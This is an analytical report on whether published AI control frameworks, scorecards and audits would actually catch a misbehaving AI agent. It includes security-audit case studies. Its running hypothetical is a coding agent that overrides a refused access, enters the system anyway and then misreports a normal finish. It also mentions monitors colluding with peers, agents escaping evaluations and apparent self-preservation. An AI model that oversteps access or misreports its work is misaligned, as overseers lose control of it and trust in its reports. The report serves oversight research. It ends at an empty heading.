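# Testing whether a published AI control framework would actually stop a misbehaving agent

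## What AI control frameworks promise and what it means to test one

An AI control framework is a published document that sets out measures for keeping AI systems under control. Companies that build advanced AI describe the measures they apply to their own models, while governments and standards bodies recommend measures for others. Testing a framework means finding out whether its measures would detect and stop an AI agent that misbehaves. Checking whether the document is complete is a separate exercise, and a framework can do well on one and badly on the other.

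### Agents, misbehaviour and controls

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human direction. Asked about a software bug, a chatbot replies with text, while a coding agent opens the files, changes them, runs the tests and may deploy the new version. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), how much an agent can do depends on two properties. Its "action-space" is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. A coding agent with little of either can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read one, while an agent with a lot of both browses the web, writes code and deploys it on its own.

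A misbehaving agent is one that acts outside its authorisation. The cause may be an error, overeagerness to finish the job, or a goal that its operators do not share. IMDA gives the example of an agent that proceeds without the human approval that company policy requires, which can happen without malice.

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or stops an unwanted action. Access controls limit what an agent can see, use or change. Guardrails check its behaviour before, during or after it acts, and approval rules make it wait for a person. Logs record what it did for later review. Some controls are only instructions to the agent, but for higher-risk actions IMDA prefers controls that the surrounding system enforces, such as blocking a tool rather than telling the agent not to use it. Agents are harder to control than human staff because they act so quickly that oversight may not catch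 an unauthorised action before it does harm. People who must approve a constant stream of requests also grow tired and start to approve them without checking.

### Three kinds of framework

Company safety frameworks set out how an AI developer will deal with severe risks from its most advanced models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Usually, the company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and if the model crosses a threshold, the company strengthens its safeguards or halts deployment or development. All twelve companies described safeguards for models in use and some form of accountability. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

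Most of what these frameworks promise concerns people misusing a model. METR describes the deployment safeguards as measures against unauthorised use of a model's dangerous capabilities, and the threats that companies most often considered were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control under those names. A company could therefore keep every promise in its safety framework and still have few controls on a coding agent that accesses systems it should not.

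Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is among those that do cover the problem, but its commitment to add safeguards is conditional. It sets a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness", which a model reaches when Google can no longer rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. It commits to adding safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, only if it judges the risk from internal use unacceptable without them. Google acknowledges that such assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

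A second group of documents covers how a company controls the AI agents it uses internally. One example is Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap, which is easier to test than a safety framework because its scope is narrower and its controls are more concrete.

General standards are written for any organisation that uses AI. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system (its policies, responsibilities and procedures), and companies can seek certification against it. Singapore's framework is more specific to agents. A government minister launched it at Davos in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after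 feedback from more than 60 companies. It gives some advice on testing, such as attempting disallowed actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions hold.

A general standard can be tested only once a company adopts it and states which systems it covers, who is responsible and what will happen when something goes wrong, because the standard itself contains no promises about any particular agent.

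### The AI Control Roadmap

Google DeepMind published the Roadmap on 18 June 2026. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026), the company's blog post about it, starts from the cautious assumption that a highly capable agent might not be aligned with the company's goals and might act in unexpected ways. Alignment, which here means training a model to be safe and helpful, remains the primary defence. The Roadmap adds a layer of security for cases where alignment is imperfect.

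That layer treats the company's own agents as possible insider threats, like potentially rogue employees who already have access to the office. Google DeepMind modelled its taxonomy on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' tactics that cybersecurity defenders have long used. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (Kahn, 2026) lists the taxonomy's three categories of threat: loss of control, which includes a model setting up a hidden deployment that nobody monitors; work sabotage, which includes quietly degrading safety research; and direct harm, which includes destroying critical assets. Breaking an attack into smaller steps gives defenders something to look for before the damage occurs, and Shah and Flynn add that it lets staff run drills on the defences.

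The comparison with employees has limits. Four Flynn, the laboratory's vice president of security and privacy, told Kahn that permissions based on a job role can fail for agents, because one agent may do the work of several roles and it may be unclear whom it is working for. Flynn wants permissions that change with the task, so that an agent might have access to a database for one job and lose it minutes later. This complicates testing, because whether an agent was allowed into a system may depend on what it was doing at the time.

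The Roadmap grades its safeguards on two scales. Detection levels, D1 to D4, depend on how well a model could evade detection. At present the company reads the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Shah and Flynn expect this to become insufficient as models grow aware of oversight or reason without visible text. The company would then have to analyse the model's behaviour and perhaps inspect its inner workings. Prevention and response levels, R1 to R3, depend on how capable the model is of carrying out an attack. Staff can review transcripts of low-risk, reversible actions after a delay and repair the damage, but the system has to block the most dangerous actions before the agent takes them.

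Keeping the two scales separate makes sense, since a model might be good at hiding but have little power to do damage, or the reverse. But the choice between delayed review and blocking also depends on the action, so to know what the Roadmap requires in a given case, a tester needs both the levels the company has assigned to the model and the company's judgement of how risky the action is.

It is unclear how much of this was running in June 2026. The document, which the company labelled version 0.1, proposed about 15 mitigations. Kahn reports that the company called it a work in progress and hoped to fold it into the Frontier Safety Framework once it matured. Flynn said that "some of this is in production" and named access control, detection and chain-of-thought monitoring as areas where much had been done. Flynn also said that a significant amount was "in place and underway", but a tester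 needs to know which measures are already in place and which are still underway.

The blog post is more definite about monitoring. The company had an internal prototype that reviewed coding agents' work after the fact and passed findings to people. It had analysed a million coding tasks and used the results to help build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark, which let it respond immediately to problems such as accidental data deletion. Much of the rest was conditional on future models. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* describes infrastructure to limit an agent's access or shut it down in real time as something companies might eventually need to build. A month later, Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that their team had worked with Google's security staff to integrate monitoring into internally deployed agents and was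 still improving its quality, coverage and efficiency. Shah and Flynn say the company judges its monitoring by coverage, recall and time to response, but they give no values for these measures.

Most of the events that the monitor flagged across the million coding tasks did not come from adversarial intent. Shah and Flynn write that these events "often" resulted from the agent misinterpreting its task or being overeager to achieve the user's goal. Axios made the stronger claim that most incidents were misunderstandings or overly aggressive pursuit of a goal. Shah and Flynn's wording is safer because it allows for flagged events with other innocent causes, including false alarms.

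The finding is also limited because it describes only flagged events, and an agent that concealed its behaviour well would be the least likely to appear among them. The million is the number of tasks, and the post does not state how many of them the monitor flagged. Still, the result fits other evidence that intent is hard to infer from behaviour. Shah and Farquhar mention a case in which a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and the researchers traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. An overeager agent can delete a database as thoroughly as a hostile one, so a test of controls should cover both, and it should not assume that the agent will try to hide or that it will not.

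### A coding agent that reports success

Suppose that a company lets a coding agent change its software. In its framework the company promises that:

- it logs the agent's actions;
- a monitor, itself an AI model, reviews the agent's activity and flags what looks wrong;
- a human reviewer examines the flags;
- the agent needs approval for high-risk actions;
- the company has the power to shut the agent down.

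On one task, the agent tries to use a system and is denied access. It gets into the system anyway, completes the task and reports that it finished normally.

The controls are ordinary. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which IMDA presents as a case study, has comparable approval rules. It reads files without asking, but by default it needs approval to edit files, run commands or make network requests. The misbehaviour is ordinary too. The agent entered a system after a refusal, then left the entry out of its report. A manager who reads only the report learns that the work is done. The outcome depends on whether another control reveals the entry and on how the company responds.

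The example does not include the agent's motive. The agent may have treated the refusal as a technical fault to work around or been pursuing something its operators would never have approved, and the company will not know which when it has to respond.

### Five questions for a test

To find out whether the company's framework would have stopped this agent, a tester has to answer five questions:

1. Does a promised control apply to this action?
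2. Is the control in place?
3. Does it notice the action?
4. Does someone have the authority to act?
5. Does that person, or an automatic system, act in time?

Whether a control applies depends on its scope. The company promised to require approval for high-risk actions, but it may have meant deletions and software releases, and accessing an internal system may be neither. Default settings also matter. At Tencent, approval to edit files lasts for one session, whereas approval to run a command can be permanent for a project, and users or organisations can choose more permissive settings for low-risk projects. Two teams using the same product may therefore have promised rather different things. The same issue arises for a whole company at Google, where the promise of internal monitoring takes effect only after a judgement about risk.

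A control that applies to an agent on paper may not exist, or may exist only for other agents. Companies often write frameworks in the present tense, whether they are describing plans, prototypes or finished systems. For the coding agent, the tester would check that logging is switched on for this agent and this system, that the monitor receives the logs, and that a shutdown mechanism exists and somebody can operate it.

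The most serious doubts concern whether misbehavior would be noticed. The Roadmap relies on trusted AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that this arrangement breaks if the monitor does not flag failures because it is "protecting its peer". After agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, AI laboratories quickly tightened restrictions, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. These arguments do not show that any particular monitor fails, but they are reasons to measure what a monitor catches before relying on it.

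Noticing also depends on people, since a monitor may flag the coding agent's entry and a tired reviewer may dismiss the flag. IMDA recommends that organisations track how often human overseers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to decide, because few rejections or very short response times may be signs that they are approving by reflex. But a reviewer who rarely objects may be supervising a well-behaved agent, and to tell the difference someone has to put a bad action in front of the reviewer.

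Frameworks commonly assign authority in the abstract, which makes it easy to overlook. Google leaves the decision on whether residual risk is acceptable to "the appropriate governance function" and devotes one paragraph to its governance structure, which it describes as clearly defined and allocated. That may be accurate, but an outsider cannot tell from it who could halt an agent on a Sunday night. In the example, the reviewer who confirms the flag may be able to suspend the agent at once, or may have to find a manager who then has to find the software's owner. IMDA's suggestion that the system deny an action by default when the human supervisors are unreachable would be a partial remedy.

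What counts as "in time" depends on the harm. If the coding agent only changed a file, a reviewer can undo that the next morning. If it sent customer data outside the company, nobody can retrieve it, and a correct flag an hour later helps mainly with the investigation. This is why the Roadmap separates delayed review from blocking in advance.

The questions correspond to a distinction that auditors have long used for all kinds of controls. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US government's rulebook on the subject, describes designing, implementing and operating an effective control system. A control is well designed if it would deal with the problem when working exactly as intended, so whether it applies is a question about design. It is implemented if the organisation has built it and switched it on. It operates effectively if it works in practice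 over time, which includes noticing the action and responding soon enough.

The authority to stop an agent depends on all three stages. A framework can give a role that authority (design), and the company can appoint someone and provide the necessary access (implementation), but that person can still hesitate when the flag arrives (operation). The design can also make intervention too late. If the monitor reviews transcripts once a day, it cannot prevent a deletion that takes a minute, however careful the review is.

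Design, implementation and operating effectiveness require different evidence. A careful reader of the framework can judge much of its design. Checking implementation requires a look at the company's systems. Testing operating effectiveness requires repeated trials or records of how the controls performed over months, because a single successful trial shows only that a control worked once, under that trial's conditions. Outsiders who score frameworks usually have only the published document, so they can establish that the company promised a monitor for its coding agent, but not whether the monitor would have flagged the entry.

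## How published frameworks are scored today

Several organisations grade AI companies' published frameworks in much the same way. They draw up criteria, such as whether the company has named someone responsible for each risk, and decide what counts as evidence, which may be the framework alone or may include other documents and the company's answers to a questionnaire. Graders then mark each criterion on a scale, and the marks are combined into a total, often with some criteria weighted more than others. METR also compares company frameworks, but it records only whether an element is present (nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, for instance) and does not grade its quality.

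### A rubric from 2024

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a rubric for grading frameworks when only four companies had a framework. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga and colleagues (2024) proposed grading each framework from A to F on each of seven criteria, which they divided into 21 indicators. They did not grade any companies.

Two of the criteria, credibility and robustness, concern effectiveness, meaning whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. To judge credibility, graders look for a causal explanation of how the measures reduce risk, empirical evidence for it, and agreement among experts. For the coding agent, a credible framework would explain how a monitor's flag leads to someone stopping the agent and cite experiments in which similar monitors caught unauthorised access. To judge robustness,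 graders consider what happens when a measure fails or circumstances change. They look for safety margins, backup measures, regular revisions and stress tests, in which the company works through worst cases or asks outsiders to challenge its assumptions.

Three further criteria concern adherence. Feasibility is whether the company can keep its promises, compliance is whether its staff are likely to do so, and empowerment is whether those staff have enough resources and independence. Regular drills and protection from interference by a product team count in a company's favour here. A separate criterion, external scrutiny, covers expert reviews of the framework and audits of its implementation.

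Wording is scored mainly under transparency, which accounts for three of the 21 indicators. A framework does well on this criterion if its commitments are clear, it leaves out nothing important and the company gives its reasons. Wording had a larger role in an earlier exercise for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, 15 researchers gave companies 0 to 2 points for how clearly their policies matched each of 42 practices on a government list. Clear wording is useful because a tester cannot check a commitment that two readers understand differently, but it doesn't show that the monitor a company describes would work.

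Graders using the rubric can judge transparency from the document, but effectiveness and adherence are harder to grade because they depend on facts about the company. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways of grading. In a survey, independent experts assign grades. In a Delphi study, they also see one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then revise their grades. In an audit, the graders get confidential information, interview staff and may watch or perform safety tests. Alaga and colleagues think audits are particularly useful for grading credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, although audits take longer and depend on the company's cooperation.

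Adding up the grades is also a problem because the rubric has no weights. Alaga and colleagues point out that a framework with an F for both effectiveness criteria and an A for everything else "would not be praiseworthy", but if an A counts as 5 and an F as 0, its average is 25/7, or about 3.6, which falls between a C and a B. They suggest multiplying the marks for effectiveness, adherence and assurance (transparency and external scrutiny), so that a very low mark in one category drags down the total and good documentation can't make up for an ineffective control. Their formula also has a weight for each category, but the weights multiply every company's total by the same constant and so cannot change the ranking. The scorecards that followed have nevertheless used averages.

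### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed of these scorecards comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They call the result an aspirational benchmark. They used only the frameworks as evidence, so a company got no credit for a practice described only in a research paper or model documentation.

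A criterion that the framework does not mention gets 0%, and one that it meets to the highest possible standard gets 100%. The possible scores in between are 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%. Phrases such as "may consider" score lower than firm commitments. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance, then two colleagues checked all the scores for consistency. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (which includes the safeguards) and risk governance. Anthropic, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, for an overall score of 34%.

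That was the highest total, followed by OpenAI's 33%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these with the usual weights. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would reach 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the ceiling 75%.

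The peer ceiling is a good answer to a company that calls stronger commitments impractical, since some competitor has already made each one. It is less informative about how well the combined framework would control an agent. If every company is weak on a criterion, copying the best of them does not help much, and Stelling and colleagues found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry. Companies mostly described open research directions instead of measures they would apply. Safeguards against misalignment are also only part of one of the four groups, so a company could raise its total considerably without changing anything that affects its coding agents.

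Anthropic's score is out of date, because the latest version of the study still assesses its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind each mark, so readers can check for leniency.

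A more basic limitation is that a company's implementation should appear "complete, robust, and mature" to earn 90% on a criterion, but the graders have seen only a description of it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether commitments are present and cannot tell whether the processes behind them are any good. For instance, a company could define capability thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

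### Control in the Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, uses broader evidence and gives its graders more discretion. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results on nine companies up to 3 June. They also sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. The experts used 37 indicators with no fixed weights, so each decided which mattered most. The Institute averaged their grades.

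Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had not published a framework. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, partly because reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams. That credit is reasonable, but it means the "Safety Frameworks" grade reflects more than frameworks.

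The reviewers' comments are often more useful than the grades for judging whether an agent would be stopped, because they address who has the authority to act. The reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on severe risks. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt deployment independently of the executives, and they found that xAI had no defined decision-making authority at all. However, these comments concern decisions about whole models, and the authority to suspend one agent mid-task may lie with someone much more junior.

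The indicator closest to this report's subject is "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions", which the Institute places under existential safety. It covers whether a company has systems, or concrete plans for systems, to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour by models it uses internally. General statements about monitoring do not count, and research counts only if the company also reports its plans or progress in applying it.

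What the Institute found varies a great deal in kind:

- OpenAI described a system already in use. A powerful reasoning model reviews the full record of the company's standard internal coding agents, including their chains of thought and their use of tools, and alerts staff to actions that may conflict with the user's intent or company policy.
- Anthropic stated a goal, which was to log all critical AI development activity and have AI analyse the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. The promise is attached to a capability threshold for automated research.
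- Google DeepMind's entry consists of the conditional promise in its Frontier Safety Framework. The Institute stopped collecting evidence 15 days before the company published its AI Control Roadmap.
- Meta promised regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, without tying them directly to misalignment.

The Institute found no public plan for the remaining five companies. But one of them, Z.ai, said in the survey that it logs all internal use, keeps the logs for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal activity and monitors suspicious outputs live. If this is accurate, Z.ai may have more control over its internal agents than some companies with a published framework.

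The experts gave each company a single grade for existential safety, which covers control along with long-term strategy, published safety research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and every other company an F. How much monitoring counted toward the grade is unknown, and the grade alone doesn't show that OpenAI reported a monitor in operation while Anthropic reported only a plan for one.

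### A score for control practices alone

Guidelight AI Standards assessed control more directly in August 2026, scoring five companies from 0 to 5 on each of six control practices. According to published accounts, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 2.50, Google 1.50, xAI 0.83 and Meta 0.67. The weakest practice was the containment plan, in which a company decides in advance what it will revoke, restrict or shut down if it catches an AI undermining control.

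This is the most relevant scorecard for the coding agent because strength in other areas, such as biosecurity, cannot raise the score. A weak result on containment plans is also worrying because a company without such a plan may detect the agent's entry and then lose hours deciding which of the agent's permissions to withdraw and whether that would break something else.

Companies with the same average can still have very different scores on individual practices. If the averages are plain means of whole-number scores, a 2.50 is 15 points out of 30. A company could get this with a mix of twos and threes, or with full marks on three practices and zero on the other three. In the second case, it might have an excellent monitor and no way to act on what the monitor flags.

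The five companies that Guidelight assessed also appear in the other two scorecards:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: total | Future of Life Institute: safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute: existential safety | Guidelight: control practices (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | D+ | 2.50 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | D+ | 2.50 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | C | D | 1.50 |
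| Meta | 21% | C- | F | 0.67 |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | 0.83 |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in every column, but the columns aren't all independent, because the Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence in preparing its own. Lower down, the order depends on what the graders count. SaferAI scores Meta slightly above Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to Meta's more explicit commitments on risk modelling and post-release monitoring, and to Google DeepMind's heavier use of discretionary phrases. Google is well ahead of Meta on control practices, however. A company's rank for written commitments is therefore an uncertain guide to its rank for control, even before anyone has tested the controls.

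### Full marks and a missed agent

Suppose the company with the coding agent gets the highest possible score on the Institute's monitoring indicator. It has a concrete monitoring plan that takes effect at stated capability thresholds. It has published its method for control evaluations, which test whether its safeguards would hold against an uncooperative model, and it has a protocol for investigating a model that may be scheming. Could it still miss the agent that entered a system after a refusal and then reported that it had finished normally?

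A company could satisfy the indicator and still miss an agent's unauthorised entry into a system. The agent may run on a model below the capability threshold at which the company has promised to start monitoring. That threshold might be sensible for a model capable of elaborate deception, but an overeager agent does not need to be especially capable to work around a refusal. Alternatively, the monitor may be running but not receiving logs from the system the agent entered, or it may receive them and fail to recognise the entry as unauthorised, since the agent's permissions depend on the task. The company would need to know the monitor's coverage and recall to rule out these failures, and it can satisfy the indicator without publishing either. A published method for control evaluations comes closest to providing this information, but a company can have a method and still get poor results.

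The same question applies to a criterion about response. *Risk Governance* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 table of SaferAI's criteria, includes the item "the company has defined escalation procedures in case of incidents". A company might deserve full marks for specifying who receives a report, how serious an incident must be before it goes to a senior manager, and who can order a shutdown at night. These details would help once someone had reported the coding agent, but the agent reported success, and if the monitor raises no flag either, nobody will know there is an incident to escalate. Even if the monitor does raise a flag, the procedure may fail the first time anyone uses it, for instance because the person on duty lacks the access to suspend the agent.

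The escalation procedure counts for a quarter of the decision-making score, which is a quarter of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company without one would therefore lose only about 1.6 percentage points (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), even though it could lose the chance to intervene with the coding agent. The weights don't account for the way one missing control can make several others useless, which was the reason for multiplying in the 2024 rubric, though they may fairly summarize how much each practice contributes to risk management in general.

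### What the graders can reply

The scorers could fairly object that they never claimed to test controls. Outsiders see only what companies disclose, and the Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues say they chose practices that they think companies should document publicly. On that view, a company deserves a low score even if it does better in private, because the public cannot hold it to a practice it hasn't disclosed. Publication can also have legal consequences. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is still unclear what will count as a violation.

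Their best argument, I think, is a simpler one, that a missing control cannot work.

If the company has no monitor, a tester doesn't need a live test to know that monitoring would not have caught the coding agent. Scorecards can find such gaps across many companies with little effort, which helps testers decide where to look first. A gap in a public document is weaker evidence, because the company may have a control that its framework doesn't mention, as Z.ai's survey answers suggest. A low mark is therefore a reason to ask the company whether it has the control, and even after a high mark a tester has reason to ask for evidence that the control works.

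Some criteria already cover more than whether a company has made a promise. The 2024 rubric includes empirical evidence and audits of implementation. Stelling and colleagues give credit for what they call key control indicators, which are measurable signs of how well a safeguard works, together with the level the company must reach. For example, a company might commit to a monitor that flags at least 95% of staged unauthorised entries. That would improve the framework considerably, because a tester could run the trials and compare the result with the target. However, the company would earn its marks for setting the target, whether or not the monitor met it.

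Outside review has a similar weakness. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can score well by committing to a third-party audit and then choose auditors who lack the necessary expertise or independence. The Institute's reviewers also found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and those evaluations mostly measure what a model can do, not whether the company's controls would stop it. Outside testers with access to a company's systems can measure the controls directly, and a scorecard that used their results would have much better evidence for its marks.

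For now, the scores depend on an assumption, which Stelling and colleagues state explicitly, that better frameworks correlate with lower risk. This is plausible, since a company that has thought carefully about escalation is probably more likely to have someone on duty. But nobody has shown how strong the relationship is for AI agents. The closest evidence comes from security certification, where organisations have been passing checklist audits for much longer.

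## What security audits show about checklists

A compliance auditor checks an organisation against each requirement of a written standard and reports where it falls short. Retailers, power companies and public bodies that hold tax records have undergone these audits for years, often with large fines at stake. Some suffered a breach soon after passing, so their experience helps in judging how far a passed audit can be relied on.

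### What an auditor checks

The audit starts with its scope, meaning the systems, sites and teams it covers. For each requirement, the auditor then asks for evidence, such as a written policy, an interview, a system's settings or a set of records. If there are too many records to read, the auditor reads a sample. The company can usually fix any problems the auditor finds before receiving its certificate.

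Suppose the standard requires a human reviewer at the company with the coding agent to examine every flag from the monitor. An auditor could read the procedure, confirm that the reviewer's queue exists, or draw 25 flags from the past year and check what the reviewer did with each. In SOC 2, a common audit for technology companies, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period of months. Two companies can therefore advertise SOC 2 reports based on quite different evidence.

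If the reviewer ignored one flag in 50, the sample of 25 would still have about a 60% chance of including no ignored flags (0.98 to the power of 25). A larger sample would reduce that chance, but no sample of flags can reveal an unauthorised entry that the monitor never flagged. To find such a miss, the auditor would have to search the underlying logs or stage an unauthorised entry.

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) reports that all four compliance experts consulted for the study had seen auditors use a standard as a line-by-line checklist, although NIST insists that compliance programmes were never meant for that. It also reports that one to three people conduct an on-site audit under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to companies that handle card payments. At an electricity company, four to seven auditors typically spend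 a week on site every three years.

### Certified, then breached

Target, the American retailer, passed its payment-card audit in September 2013. That November, attackers got into its network and went on to steal about 40 million customers' card details. According to a 2014 staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee, the attackers entered with a supplier's credentials and apparently moved from a less sensitive part of the network to the part that held customer data. Target's security software raised automated warnings as they installed their malware, but the company appeared not to respond.

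A certificate that can lose its value within two months is poor evidence about a system that changes every week, as many AI agents do. This holds even if, as defenders of a standard can argue, a breached company must have fallen out of compliance after the audit. A certificate may also cover only part of a company's systems. Stevens and colleagues criticised the 2016 version of PCI DSS for applying its safeguards only to the part of a network that holds card data, so a company could pass with no security controls anywhere else. An AI company could similarly include the agents it sells and leave out the ones its own engineers use.

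The unanswered warnings are the most relevant part of the Target case, because they show that a control detected the problem but the company did not act. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), documented the same failure in more detail at Capita, an outsourcing company. Whether Capita held a certificate matters less here than how its controls performed.

In March 2023, a Capita employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert and took some automatic action within ten minutes, but Capita did not quarantine the device for 58 hours, according to *Lessons from the ICO's Capita enforcement action*, a summary by the law firm Trethowans. Capita's policy was to respond to 95% of such alerts within one hour. The ICO found that the security operations centre was understaffed and had performed well below Capita's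 target for at least six months before the attack.

Penetration testers, who are hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses, had also warned Capita about weak control of privileged accounts. Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO issues a £14 million fine for poor data security* reports that they raised this repeatedly in the months before the incident. Capita had neither fixed the problem nor shared the finding across the group.

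Capita had an alerting system, a response target and penetration tests, so an auditor could have ticked all three off a checklist. Checking how often the company met its target would have revealed the weakness months before the attacker found it. After the breach, the ICO judged the company against Capita's own response targets. HSF Kramer's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches* reports that the ICO rejected Capita's argument that these targets were irrelevant. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) advises other organisations to make sure that their key controls operate effectively.

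The same question applies to the coding agent. A company that promises human review of flags can record how long each flag waited and what share the reviewer handled within the target time. These records would show whether anyone acts on the flags, though not what the monitor missed.

Audits also affect when companies work on security. An assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often delay fixing the weaknesses that penetration testers find, then assign one or two full-time employees to the job for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Electricity companies often spend a year preparing. A company's security may therefore be at its best when the auditor arrives, and the auditor can't easily tell whether it is usually worse.

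Some rules discourage good controls. Two sections of PCI DSS required extra checks only if a company had installed a particular optional control, so a company without it had fewer checks to fail. Electricity regulators could fine companies for problems the companies had found and reported themselves. An expert who had helped write the electricity standards thought this encouraged companies to do the minimum, since extra precautions might uncover a violation. An AI company would be similarly tempted to do the minimum if a regulator fined it for every incident its monitor uncovered.

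The law can also reward businesses simply for adopting a recognised framework. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes an Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This protection gives businesses more reason to adopt the controls than to test whether they would stop an attacker.

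### What perfect compliance leaves open

Poor execution could explain the failures at Target and Capita. To exclude that explanation, Stevens and colleagues assumed that a company followed a standard perfectly and looked for the security problems that would remain.

Six researchers, with an average of 14 years of experience in digital security, audited three American standards: the tax authority's rules for protecting federal tax information, PCI DSS, and one of the standards for the electric grid. At least three of them read each standard line by line and noted any requirement that could weaken security if a company implemented it as written. They kept only the issues that everyone auditing that standard agreed on. They then rated each issue for probability and severity, and combined the two ratings into a level of risk.

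They found 148 issues:

| Standard | Controls | Issues | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Only 28 of the 148 issues were high or extremely high risk. In the largest group, 76 issues, the standard left out instructions that a company would need to carry out the requirement securely. The researchers called these under-defined processes. For example, the grid standard required companies to install software patches but did not require a test environment, so a company could apply an untested patch directly to systems that supply power.

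Several of the other issues would matter for an AI agent. The tax rules limited people's access to data to what they needed to know, but had no equivalent limit for machines. They required an inventory of the devices on a network but didn't require checking it against the devices that were supposed to be there, so a rogue device could be listed as legitimate. A company could make the same mistake with a register of its agents. The grid standard required companies to keep logs for 90 days, but a skilled intruder can remain undetected for years.

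To check their judgement, the researchers gave 49 of the issues to four experts who worked with the standards. The experts confirmed 36, meaning that they had seen the problem or its consequences in practice. They considered another 10 plausible and rejected three. This is good evidence that the problems are real, but the confirmation rate of about three-quarters may not apply to all 148 issues, because the researchers deliberately gave the experts more of the serious ones. The experts confirmed 35 of the 40 issues they reviewed from the tax and payment-card standards, but only one of the nine from the grid standard.

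The grid expert said that other standards in the same family covered some of the gaps. Stevens and colleagues had read each document in isolation, so they could identify gaps in a standard's requirements but not in a typical company's practice. The New York City officials who reviewed the tax issues likewise had defences beyond the requirements, including a system that alerted staff whenever a new device joined the network. *Above and Beyond*, a follow-up study by Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), starts from the observation that organisations add their own measures to fill such gaps. A company that only follows the standard lacks this protection.

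None of the three standards had a clear channel for reporting security problems in the standard itself. The researchers tried nine times to reach the tax authority and received only automated replies. The payment-card council was more responsive and had already decided to extend the next version of its standard to the whole network. People who write AI control frameworks could easily avoid this problem by publishing an address for such reports and a date for the next revision.

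### The percentages in an audit of AI documents

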